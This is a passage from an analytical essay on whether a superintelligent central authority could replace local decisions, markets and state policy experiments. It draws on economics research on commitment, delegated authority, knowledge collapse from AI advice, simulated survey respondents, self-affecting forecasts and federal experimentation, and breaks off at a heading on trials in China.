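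Williamson answers that the plan depends on four promises. The buyer promises to let the supplier's managers keep what their unit earns, and the managers promise to look after equipment they no longer own. The buyer also promises to intervene only when there is a real gain, and to report that gain truthfully and share it. None of these promises is self-enforcing. For example, the buyer now controls the accounts and can shift profits by changing a depreciation charge. An impartial arbiter who saw everything and cost nothing could hold both sides to their word, but firms have no such arbiter.

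*Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* (2006), a post on Organizations and Markets, a blog about the economics of firms, objects that careless managers and doctored accounts don't show that intervening is itself costly. The objection matters here because better records might fix both problems.

Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, finds a more general cause. He argues that every solution economists have offered depends on an owner who stays involved after signing the contract and can't promise to act as an outsider would. The owner doesn't have to be greedy. In one of his models, a manager works hard partly to prove that he is good. If the owner can observe the manager's ability directly, poor results won't change the owner's opinion of him, so the manager has less reason to work and the owner would be better off knowing less. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts,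 whom Crémer quotes, add that people waste time lobbying a boss who can intervene, and that the boss can't promise to ignore them because some of what they say is worth acting on.

An AI might be able to make promises that a human owner can't. Suppose the centre's decisions came from a program that anyone could read, and the program had a rule never to overrule a town on its school timetable. The town could check the rule without trusting anyone's character. The program could also keep the accounts by a published method, which would make it something like Williamson's missing arbiter.

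Nobody can yet read the weights of a large AI model and say reliably what it will do in a new situation, and a superintelligence might be even harder to check. A simple lock, such as a program that stops the town's computers from accepting any instruction about timetables, would be easier to inspect. But whoever controls the machines can replace the program, so the promise would be only as firm as the laws and the division of power that protect the lock.

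Even if everyone can verify the centre's promise to step in only when its estimate is better, the town has less reason to learn, because its own view will count only when the centre has nothing better. To keep people trying, the centre must sometimes hold back when stepping in would help. If it binds itself to hold back on all questions of a certain kind, the town has the final say on them, which is local decision. Inspectable rules might therefore solve the problem of commitment, but the centre would be committing to give the town power.

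### People who expect to be overruled

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why holding back can help. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what happens. A boss who knows too little to judge a proposal approves it, so the person who made it has real authority without formal authority.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate each spend effort finding out which of several projects are good. Call them the centre and the town. Let *p* be the centre's chance of finding out, *b* the value to the town of its own favourite project, and *r* the share of *b* that it gets on average from the centre's favourite. If the centre can overrule it, the town's knowledge matters only when the centre has found out nothing, so its reward for learning is

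(1 − *p*)*b*.

If the town has the final say, its knowledge always matters, but without it the town could still have adopted the centre's favourite. The reward is then

(1 − *rp*)*b*,

which is larger whenever *r* is below 1. As *p* approaches 1, a town that the centre can overrule stops learning altogether.

The table gives an example with *r* = 0.5, where the centre values its favourite at 1 and the town's favourite at 0.9. I assume that the town's chance of finding out equals its reward divided by *b*, and that *p* is fixed.

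| Centre's chance of finding out | Town's chance if the centre can overrule it | Town's chance if it has the final say | Value to the centre if it can overrule | Value to the centre if the town has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 60 percent | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 95 percent | 5 percent | 53 percent | 0.95 | 0.92 |

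With these numbers, the centre gains by giving up the final say if its own chance of finding out is below 87.5 percent, and loses if it is higher. Aghion and Tirole reach the same general conclusion, that a very well-informed boss should keep authority because the subordinate's initiative hardly matters any more. This reason for local decision therefore weakens as a superintelligence's knowledge improves. But the last two columns measure only what the centre wants. In the bottom row, the town gets 0.61 of the value of its favourite project, net of its effort, if it has the final say and 0.48 if it doesn't.

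Aghion and Tirole also find that a busy boss encourages initiative, because subordinates know that she can't check everything. A minister responsible for a thousand towns has to approve most of what they propose, whatever the law allows. A superintelligence could study every proposal, so it could take real authority away from the towns without any change in the law. The towns might also tell it less. If a town's interests differ widely from the centre's, it does better to keep quiet about what it knows when the centre can overrule it, but it gains from a better-informed centre when it has the final say.

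### Advice that replaces learning

People who keep the final say may also stop learning because good advice is easy to get. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives an example in which somebody must decide on treatment for a patient who has one of three possible conditions. Without AI, she pays for tests before deciding. The AI identifies the severe condition perfectly but doesn't distinguish between the other two. When it rules out the severe one, she neither treats nor tests. Her decisions become about 17.6 percent less valuable, yet she is better off overall because she saves the cost of testing. The loss in decision value can't occur if there are only two possible conditions. Under a different assumption about costs, she is also worse off overall.

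In that example, the loss affects only one decision. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when people also learn from one another. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms. Someone who makes an effort to learn the specific knowledge also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. She gets no reward for this, so people learn too little even without AI. When AI offers specific advice in the model, people make less effort to learn, and the shared stock of knowledge shrinks.

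The model measures the stock by its precision, *X*, which is high when people's estimates are accurate. If *e* is the effort each person makes, the next generation's stock, *X*′, follows from

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *ke*) + *d*.

Here *k* measures how much effort adds once people have pooled what they learn, and *d* measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. When little general knowledge is left, the effort needed to keep it from shrinking is proportional to *X*². The elasticity of effort is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 percent, and the effort people choose to make is proportional to *X* raised to half that elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, effort falls faster than the amount needed as *X* shrinks, and a society that starts with too little knowledge ends up with none. Sufficiently accurate AI leads to this collapse from any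 starting point.

An elasticity above 4 means that effort responds very strongly, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the actual figure. They point out that compulsory medical training, for example, makes effort less elastic. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes summaries of the model for often omitting the elasticity condition.

Below 4, general knowledge does not collapse suddenly, but more accurate advice still reduces it. Under a further technical condition, people's welfare rises and then falls as the AI becomes more accurate, so an intermediate accuracy is best. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could deliberately make the advice less accurate. If knowledge had already fallen too low, the regulator could first withhold advice for a period. Better sharing of what people learn always helps.

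These results assume that the AI supplies specific advice without adding enough general knowledge of its own, which is the assumption a superintelligence is most likely to break. In one extension, AI produces general knowledge without human effort, as it can in formal proofs, where a computer checks the answers. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, though better advice still lowers it. Acemoglu and colleagues claim this result only where the AI's discoveries can't fully replace human ones. If a superintelligence discovered far more than people ever had, losing the human contribution would do little harm to decisions, as long as people could rely on the machine.

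The evidence so far concerns only the first steps of the process. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, after people turned to AI for help, and a similar pattern on Wikipedia. Neither finding shows that programmers as a group now know less. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model is identical and never overlaps with the next, so nobody old is around to teach the young. She expects that adding older people would change the results about collapse. It is uncertain whether they could still teach the young, because in Enrique Ide's 2025 model, which Acemoglu and colleagues describe, firms automate the entry-level work in which novices used to learn from experts.

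Having the final say doesn't protect a town against this loss. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate stops learning because the boss may overrule him, but the people in Acemoglu's model stop learning even though they are free to ignore the advice. The source of the advice may matter more than who has the final say. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that pool people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. Local systems, trained on nearby or specialized data, improved learning in every environment the paper considers. Replacing them with a single global system worsened learning about at least one thing, though it could still improve learning about others.

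## Knowledge that exists only after people choose

A ministry can get a clinic to report honestly how much vaccine it needs by charging for extra doses, but only because the clinic already knows the answer. Incentives for honesty cannot reveal knowledge that nobody has yet. On the strongest reading of Hayek, much of the knowledge needed to run an economy is of this kind, because it comes into existence only when people make things, offer them for sale, and buy them or don't. If so, a central planner could collect every existing fact, compute without error, and receive only honest reports, and still not know enough to decide for everyone.

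### Contests with unknown winners

Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of his 1968 German lecture, compared markets with sporting events, examinations and prizes for poems, which would be absurd to hold if everyone knew the winner beforehand. He saw competition between firms as a method of finding facts that otherwise "would remain unknown or at least would not be used". Economists usually begin with a list of scarce goods, but Hayek objected that competition has to produce that list, because people find out through competition which things are worth making and how much they are worth. Much of this depends on people's ability to notice opportunities, an ability they can use only once prices have shown them where to look. For example, a dressmaker can't report to a ministry an idea she will have only next spring, when the price of linen falls.

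Hayek wrote that competition matters only because nobody can predict its results, and only to the extent that nobody can. If a superintelligence could reliably predict the winner in some industry, then by his reasoning competition there would be wasteful. He also granted that an economy would produce more if one computer held all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire. But he thought it unfair to judge markets by that standard, since nobody knew how to reach it. He preferred to compare them with arrangements that could exist, such as letting only authorized firms make a good, as Oklahoma's ice law did. A superintelligence might bring such a computer closer to reality, but the knowledge that people "could acquire" includes the results of everything they could try and haven't.

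Hayek admitted that his theory is hard to test. If nobody knows the facts in advance, nobody can tell how many competition has missed. The only possible test is whether societies that rely on competition discover more than those that don't, and he thought history clearly showed that they do. That record compares markets with human planners, so it is little evidence of how a superintelligence would perform.

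Hayek's phrase about unknown and unused facts covers two different situations. The economist Israel Kirzner wrote about existing opportunities that everyone has overlooked, while the economist James Buchanan wrote about choices that don't exist until people make them.

### The number beside the telephone

Kirzner (1984), in *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, imagines a man searching for the telephone number of somebody he needs to speak to. He may not realize that the number is on the list beside his telephone, that she is in the same room, or that she is the wrong person to ask. His search can succeed and still waste his time, because he can only search for what he knows he lacks. Kirzner calls being unaware of what one lacks "unknown ignorance". Central planners suffer from it more than most, since they can't know which of millions of people hold the facts they need, or that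 some of those facts exist. In a market, an overlooked opportunity leaves a gap between prices, and the prospect of profit attracts somebody alert enough to see it.

Kirzner (1997), in *Entrepreneurial Discovery and the Competitive Market Process*, distinguishes deliberate search, in which people know that something is missing, from discovery, which is always of something that nobody suspected. Teraji (2021), in *Entrepreneurship, discovery and search*, calls the first a lack of information and the second a lack of awareness. The Cosmos Institute retells another of Kirzner's stories, in which a mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething child, then sees that it is only some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't acted on them.

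Both stories give some reason to think a superintelligence could notice what people miss. The man overlooked his own list, and the mother overlooked her own marbles, because people attend to very little at a time. A system that had read the list would have given him the number, and one that knew what was in the kitchen could have suggested the toy. Kirzner's logical point still holds, because any finite mind can be ignorant of something without suspecting it, and nobody can plan a search for what they don't suspect. But entrepreneurs have the same limit. Markets add many people looking from different places, each with a reason to act on what they see. A central planner could imitate this by setting thousands of AI agents to look for waste, though copies of one model might all overlook the same things.

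Kirzner's entrepreneur mostly corrects other people's mistakes. *Creativity and/or Alertness* (Kirzner, 1999) contrasts this entrepreneur with Joseph Schumpeter's, who upsets a settled economy by introducing something new. A system could be very good at finding mistakes and still have trouble foreseeing what people will do with something new.

### An order nobody could know in advance

In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, a 1982 note, Buchanan argued that even an omniscient designer could not know how a market would turn out. He was replying to Norman Barry's remark that market order looks like the work of an all-knowing mind. Buchanan thought that defenders of markets who say such things may have "given the game away", because they imply that people come to the market with complete lists of what they want. A designer who could read those lists could then hand out the same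 goods by decree, and the market's only advantage would be that nobody has to read them.

Buchanan answered that people have no lists of preferences before they choose. They face real choices, and an economist can afterwards describe those choices as if they had followed a formula, but the choosing produced the formula. Since participants don't know what they will choose until they are in the market, he concluded that no designer could know either, unless people lack free will. This goes further than Hayek, who even in 1968 imagined a fully informed mind choosing whichever combination of goods it liked.

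Even if people don't know what they will choose until they choose, someone else may be able to predict it. A woman may not know what she will order until she has read the menu, while her husband knows before they leave the house. Many philosophers would also say that a predictable choice can be free, as when an honest person returns a lost wallet and all her friends could have predicted it.

Part of Buchanan's argument is true by definition. If a market's order is defined as whatever results from people trading, a designer can't produce it without the trading. The designer might still deliver the same goods to the same people, and the only difference would be that they hadn't chosen them. Buchanan seems content with this. He says his point comes down to the difference between judging an arrangement by its results and judging it by its process, and he wanted economists to stop treating markets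 as a means to some separately defined efficiency. Read this way, his reason for leaving people to choose isn't epistemic, because it doesn't depend on what the centre knows.

### The Walkman

Arguments like Buchanan's tend to run together three claims:

- People's wants have not yet formed.
- Nobody can predict what people will choose.
- A prediction changes people's choices once they hear it.

Any of these can be true without the others. A baby has no opinion about chocolate, but her parents can predict with some confidence that she will like it. A forecaster may know exactly what drivers will do, but only if it keeps the forecast private, because drivers who hear it may change their plans.

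The Cosmos Institute uses the Walkman, Sony's portable cassette player, to argue that a product can create its own demand. By its account, Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the player in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company. Market research had consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, but Morita had noticed that people took large stereos to the beach and listened to music in their cars. The institute argues that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman.

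That is probably right about what consumers said, but it leaves out what they did, which Morita was watching. His forecast was correct, so the Walkman looks like a case in which somebody predicted people's choices before their wants had formed. A forecaster who had watched thousands of people use their stereos, and knew how earlier portable gadgets had sold, might have reached Morita's conclusion with better grounds. Such a forecaster would have tried to predict what people would do after carrying a Walkman around for a week, rather than asking them whether they wanted one.

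A single success proves little either way, however. People rarely retell the stories of executives who overruled their researchers and lost money, so Morita may have been lucky. A fair test would have the forecaster estimate the probability of success for many products before launch, then compare those estimates with sales, including the products that failed. The test couldn't include the Walkman, because today's texts report its success and any model trained on them would already have that information.

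Two other parts of the problem look harder. Somebody had to think of the machine before anyone could forecast its sales, and a centre that is good at judging proposals won't necessarily think of the best ones. The later consequences were also less predictable than the first month's sales. The Cosmos Institute mentions effects on competitors, component makers, music sales and the place of music in everyday life. Each depended on people reacting to what others had just done. A forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time about each step has only a 35 percent chance of being right about ten steps in a row.

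### Simulated people

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI predicts individuals by asking language models to answer questions as a particular person would. An early example, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), built simulations of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives updated results. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers 83 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. A model given only basic facts such as age and sex reached 74 percent. In economic games, where people have to make choices, the simulations reached 66 percent.

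Accuracy on individual questions varied widely around the averages. In the detailed results of the 2024 study, a model was right 94 percent of the time about whether someone had been divorced, which may well come up in an interview about their life. It was right 33 percent of the time about whether they thought the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on space exploration, no better than picking one of the three answers at random.

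*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, harder test. It drew on about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers gave a language model all of a person's answers and had it play that person. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, on subjects from luxury goods to sharing false news, and compared the people with their simulated twins on 164 outcomes. They fixed the outcomes and the main performance measures in advance.

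They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between twin and person, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that misses by one point scores 0.83. They also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high if people who gave higher answers than others tended to have twins that did too.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
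|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 basic facts, such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows could be due to chance. The full record did help the model tell people apart, but Peng and colleagues note that a correlation of about 0.20 is comparable to the one between height and intelligence. The 2024 study reported much higher correlations because it compared each person's answers across questions. A model can do well on that comparison by predicting what nearly everyone likes and dislikes, even if it can't predict how people differ.

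The twins also misrepresented the group as a whole. Their average answers were about as far from the true average as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be. They were too alike, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, showed political bias and behaved more rationally than people.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that models asked to predict someone's personality often stay close to the population average. This keeps their average error low but reveals little about the person. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that describing people in more detail does not make simulations faithful to individuals. According to *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), a simulated person can give plausible answers that neither match the real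 person's nor reproduce the original survey's conclusions.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual records. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 percent of the time, against 76.8 percent for a statistical model. On questions it had not seen, about 4.5 percent of respondents would have had to change their answers for its predicted shares to be exactly right, compared with 5.1 percent for the statistical model.

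These results don't set a limit on a superintelligence. Two of the studies used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, and a centre could have records of what people buy and where they go instead of questionnaire answers. Still, the trouble doesn't look like a simple lack of intelligence, since 500 answers about a person barely improved accuracy on new questions. People are also inconsistent. In the original tests, the 2,000 Americans' twins had an accuracy of 0.72, which was 88 percent of the people's own consistency, so people matched their own earlier answers at a rate of only about 0.82.

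How much this matters depends on the decision. To plan the output of cassette players, a centre needs to know how many people will buy one, and errors about individuals partly cancel out if they aren't all in the same direction. A centre that chose for each household would need to be right about each one.

### Forecasts that people hear

The third claim, that a prediction changes what it predicts, is the one economists have worked out most precisely. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people may react to a forecast in a way that makes it false. Two 1954 papers showed that the conclusion doesn't follow. One was Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the other was Herbert Simon's paper on election polls. Simon, who was also a founder of AI research, remarked that he had learned of the problem from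 Hayek.

Suppose the centre announces each morning what share of a town's drivers will cross a bridge that day. Drivers dislike traffic, so the more crossings the centre forecasts, the fewer people cross. If the forecast is *p*, the share who cross is

0.9 − 0.5*p*.

Suppose the share of people who cross is 0.9 minus half the share the centre forecasts. If the centre forecasts 0.9, the announcement deters people and only 0.45 cross. If it allows for this effect and forecasts 0.6, the forecast is correct, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

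Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a correct forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. When the centre forecasts a single share, a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low. Because the true share responds without jumps, it must equal the forecast at some value from 0 to 1.

The result can fail if the drivers' response to the forecast isn't smooth. Suppose everyone crosses when the forecast is below one half and nobody crosses otherwise. A forecast of 0.4 makes every driver cross and a forecast of 0.5 makes none cross, so no published forecast can come true, even if the centre understands the drivers perfectly. Large crowds rarely behave like this, because some people mind traffic more than others, so the total changes gradually. The jump is more typical of a single person who wants to prove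 the forecast wrong.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the centre has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in these proofs must know how people react and how far they believe the forecast. Trial and error may help. If the centre starts with a forecast of 0.9 and then publishes each day the share of drivers who crossed the day before, its forecasts run 0.9, 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on, and the error halves each time. If drivers react three times as strongly, so that a forecast of *p* leads a share of 1.5 − 1.5*p* to cross (capped at 1), the correct forecast is still 0.6. But the same method, starting from 0.5, soon alternates daily between forecasting that everyone will cross and that nobody will.

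With many goods and traders, a correct forecast may not exist. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can get around sudden jumps in how people respond to forecasts by choosing the forecast at random. In his example, the chance that something happens is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no fixed forecast is right. But a forecaster who tosses a coin each day to choose between 50 percent and slightly more than 50 percent is right on average. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can find such rules by watching how people respond, without knowing their responses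 in advance, as long as they keep responding in the same way.

Forecasts that are right on average can still be useless. In Perdomo's example, people learn from the forecasts only that the event is about as likely as not. A forecaster who announced 0 percent would be much closer to the truth, since the event would then happen only 1 percent of the time, and announcing 100 percent would work equally well. So a forecaster rewarded for accuracy does best by pushing people to one extreme or the other. Anyone whom depositors believe has the same power over a bank run. If everyone withdraws their money when they expect a run and nobody does otherwise, a forecast of either a run or no run would come true, so the first person they believe determines which happens.

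The centre could avoid all this by keeping its forecasts secret, but it can't keep its decisions secret. If it opens an extra lane because it expects heavy traffic, drivers will see the lane.

### Limits that intelligence doesn't remove

Some systems turn tiny differences into large ones, which is what mathematicians call chaos. Suppose that any error in measuring a system's present state doubles every day. An error of ε then grows in *t* days to

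ε × 2<sup>*t*</sup>.

If errors double every day, a measurement accurate to one part in a million becomes useless for forecasting after about 20 days, since 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only 10 days. A forecaster with a perfect theory and unlimited computing power would face the same limit. Weather is the familiar example, and it affects the economy through harvests and heating bills. It is less certain whether economies are themselves chaotic.

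Chaos restricts a planner less than these figures suggest. Forecasters can predict that July in Oklahoma City will be hotter than January, even though they can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Hayek thought economics could offer only "pattern predictions" of this kind. Such predictions are enough for many purposes, and a planner who can revise the plan every morning only needs to forecast a few days ahead.

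Other powerful AIs would limit a central authority's foresight in a different way. A customs service might use one AI to decide which of two warehouses to search, while a smuggler uses another to decide where to hide his goods. If the customs AI could work out the smuggler's choice, the smuggler's AI would choose the other warehouse. Each side does best by picking at random with even odds, so the customs AI is right half the time, however intelligent it becomes. Most of economic life isn't like this. Shops, for example, want people to know their opening hours. But bargaining, competing for customers and avoiding rules all involve some incentive to be unpredictable. A central authority could escape this limit by keeping powerful AI out of everyone else's hands, but that would restrict their freedom.

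A central authority also cannot forecast its own discoveries in any detail. The philosopher Karl Popper argued, about human knowledge, that anyone who could say today exactly what they will discover next year would already have discovered it. Hayek's remark that liberty makes complete foresight impossible would apply more strongly if free people could use AI to invent things.

### The planner holds a contest

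A planner can accept nearly all of this and reply that the centre can make several music players, put them in shops and see which one people buy, so it doesn't have to predict their choice. Two of Hayek's examples, examinations and government contracts, are contests that an authority organizes.

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, doubts that AI could gain knowledge in this way. He describes AI as working out its answers beforehand and outside the market, so that it can gather what people already know but not what they learn only by acting. This fits an AI that analyses records, but an AI that opened a shop, changed its prices and watched its customers would be acting in a market too. It's hard to see why it would learn less from a week of poor sales than a human shopkeeper.

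Martinelli argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that planning with AI is impossible in principle. He distinguishes agents that find ways to reach a given goal from "proactive" agents that set themselves new ones. Entrepreneurs are proactive, and he argues that neither AI nor a public body can replace them. This seems too strong a claim about what AI could ever do, since a system told to find out what people might enjoy would have to invent many goals along the way. The objection is stronger against central control than against AI, because a central planner's agents could pursue new goals only as far as the planner allowed.

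A planner who relies on trials admits that, wherever a trial is needed, the centre doesn't know the answer beforehand. Customers must also be free to refuse, because a purchase shows what they like only if they had a choice. Households therefore have to keep the final say over what they buy.

The centre would also have to pay for attempts that it expects to fail. Suppose 100 inventors each ask for $1 million, each idea has a 2 percent chance of success, and a success is worth $100 million. Funding all of them costs $100 million and brings in $200 million on average, although the centre rightly expects each one to fail. If the centre mistakenly put the chance at 0.5 percent, it would expect to get back only $50 million, fund nobody, and never learn that it was wrong. If it funded ten as a check, all ten would have an 82 percent chance of failing, which would seem to confirm its estimate. With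 many separate investors, some would probably overestimate the chances and fund the ideas anyway.

Somebody must also decide what counts as winning. The organizers of an examination or a race don't know who will win, but they know what winning is. Sony's researchers thought a tape player had to record. A centre that agreed and offered a prize for the best portable tape recorder would have disqualified the Walkman. Hayek thought markets had an advantage because they serve the different aims of everyone who takes part, while an organization serves the aims of whoever runs it.

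The Walkman came from Morita, a Sony co-founder who overruled his own experts, so a single authority can make discoveries. But Sony could not forbid other companies to sell a tape player without a record button, and a rival could still have tried one if Morita had given in.

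## Whether a central mind could replace state experiments

A company that wants to know whether people like a music player can put it in shops and see whether it sells. Testing a policy is harder, because a government has to apply it to people who may not want it. Brandeis thought American states could run such tests for one another. For that to work, some places must have the policy while comparable places do without it. Somebody must measure the results in both and work out how much of the difference the policy caused. Other governments must then copy what worked.

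American states supply plenty of variation in policy. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed 602 state policies over seven decades. States with more capable governments were no more likely than others to adopt a new policy first. But since 1990, a state's political leaning has predicted whether it introduces partisan laws. This makes it harder to learn what a law does, because if only Republican states adopt it, a researcher can't easily separate its effects from those of everything else Republican states have in common.

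The law professors Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, call the result a "haphazard patchwork". The obstacles they list are the many other differences between states, the work of collecting and analysing data, and the need to repeat a trial under varied conditions.

The way states copy each other's policies has also changed. Until 2000, a state was more likely to adopt a policy if nearby states had done so or if its voters had preferences similar to those in states that had already adopted it. DellaVigna and Kim find that since then, party alignment has been the best predictor of copying, and policies have spread faster. States may still be learning from results, since two states run by the same party may value the same results. But a state that copies only states run by its own party misses what the others have learned.

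### What fifty states can detect

Suppose 25 states, chosen by lot, adopt a policy and the other 25 don't. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome across states, which measures how far a typical state lies from the average. Chance alone will make the averages of the two groups differ. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is

σ × √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.28σ.

Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when a policy does nothing, and detects a real effect 80 percent of the time. To meet both standards, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.8σ here. The table gives the same calculation for other ways of dividing up the places.

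| Places with the policy | Places without it | Smallest effect reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 state | 49 states | 2.8σ |
| 5 states | 45 states | 1.3σ |
| 25 states | 25 states | 0.8σ |
| 1,500 counties | 1,500 counties | 0.1σ |

An effect of 0.8σ would lift a state from the middle of the fifty to about eleventh place, and few policies have effects that large. Brandeis's single courageous state would have to move further from the average than the best of the fifty states usually is.

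The last row shows what a centre could do if it randomly assigned a policy to half of America's roughly 3,000 counties. It assumes that counties' outcomes are independent and vary no more than states' outcomes do. If they vary twice as much, because small places fluctuate more from year to year, the smallest detectable effect is 0.2 times the states' σ. Counties also affect one another when firms or patients cross the border, and some policies, such as a state income tax, can't be assigned county by county.

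State experiments can detect smaller effects than the table suggests if they compare each state with its own past. If last year's outcomes have a correlation of 0.9 with this year's, adjusting for them removes more than half of the variation, and a comparison of 25 states with 25 others could detect an effect of about 0.35σ. Counties could use the same method, so they would keep their advantage.

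A superintelligence looking at the same fifty outcomes would face the same standard error. It might reduce that error by finding better data to explain why states differ. But most of the gain in the last row comes from the power to decide which counties get the policy, and a centre could have that power without being especially intelligent.

### Why states wait for one another

States may also run too few trials, because each can save money by waiting for another to go first. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, model this problem with two districts. Each chooses a policy, represented as a point on a line, which might measure how far a health reform relies on markets. Each then decides whether to pay for an experiment that may make its policy work better. Once both know the results, each adopts one of the two policies, and loses more the further that policy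 lies from its own ideal.

In their numerical example, an experiment costs 1/4 and has a one-in-three chance of adding 1 to the policy's value. A district on its own would experiment, since it expects to gain 1/3. If a neighbour is already experimenting with the same policy, the district's own experiment matters only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which has a chance of 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. That is less than 1/4, so the district waits. Its experiment would also have been worth 2/9 to the neighbour, so the two districts together would have gained 4/9 at a cost of 1/4.

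A district can discourage its neighbour from waiting to copy it by moving its policy away from what the neighbour wants. The neighbour then has less to gain from copying and more reason to make its own policy work. This is wasteful because each district picks a policy more extreme than it would like, just to discourage copying.

Callander and Harstad then add a clumsy centre, which leaves the districts alone during the experiments but afterwards imposes one of their two policies on both. If only one policy succeeded, the centre chooses that one. Otherwise it chooses the one closer to the national median voter. Imposing a single policy is bad for the districts after the experiments, because if both policies succeeded, each district would prefer to keep its own. But it also gives each district another reason to experiment, since a district whose policy fails may have to live under its neighbour's.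 The table applies their formulas to two districts whose ideal policies are 0.3 apart.

| Who decides | Distance between the two policies | Expected gain per district |
|---|---|---|
| Both districts do what is best for the pair | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Each district decides for itself | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Each decides, then a centre imposes one policy | 0.56 | 0.21 |

In this example, the clumsy centre does better than independent districts only if the districts' ideals are less than 0.35 apart. It never does better if an experiment is at least as likely to succeed as to fail. For it to do better with more than two districts, the chance of success must also be below one divided by the number of districts. For fifty states that is 2 percent, so the model gives little reason to impose uniform rules on the United States after its states have experimented.

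Callander and Harstad deliberately modelled a clumsy centre. They note that a benevolent and powerful centre could order the districts to do what the first row describes. A superintelligence might come close to being such a centre if it knew each district's ideal and cared about both districts. But they also find that independent districts can reach the first row if a district that copies a policy pays the one that developed it. The centre would then have to set the right payment, a much smaller task than running both districts' policies.

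### Trials on the minority

A powerful centre need not be benevolent. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) models politicians who choose policy trials to win elections. The model has three districts, and a policy that succeeds in one can spread to the others in the next period. Suppose a success is worth 1 per period in each district that uses the policy, a failure loses 2, and the chance of success is 40 percent. A trial in one district loses 0.8 on average in the first period. In the second period, all three districts use the policy if it worked, which adds 1.2 on average. The country gains 0.4 overall, but the district that runs the trial loses 0.4, so no district acting alone will run one.

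Under a national government, a candidate who promises a trial in one of three districts beats a candidate who promises none, because the other two districts learn from the trial without hosting it and can outvote the third. Even if the chance of success falls to 30 percent, so that a trial leaves the country 0.2 worse off, those two districts still gain from it. Cai and Treisman conclude that independent districts usually experiment too little and a national government too much, with some voters serving as "guinea pigs". A superintelligence could tell the candidates which trials were worthwhile, but that wouldn't change which promise wins the election. A fair centre could compensate the trial district out of the others' gains.

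Cai and Treisman add that independent governments tend to duplicate one another's trials because they all pick the most promising idea, whereas a centre can spread its trials over several ideas. They also doubt that federalism made the United States a pioneer. It was 23rd of 30 rich countries to pass national laws on old-age pensions, disability benefits and support for survivors. Counting the first state laws instead moves it up only to about 18th. The comparison is crude, since much besides federalism could have delayed American social policy.

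American states nevertheless produce many new policies. Tyler and Gerken (2021) argue in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* that networks of interest groups, activists and funders are mostly responsible for getting them enacted. For example, after Republicans won control of Iowa's government in the 2016 elections, the state passed a law on public-sector unions that drew heavily on a proposal by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a national conservative group. Such groups go wherever they have political influence, so they are unlikely to choose states that would make a good comparison, and they have little reason to publicize a failure. On this account, states matter less for inventing policies than for giving groups that have lost in Washington another place to get their policies enacted.

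### Six hundred trials in China

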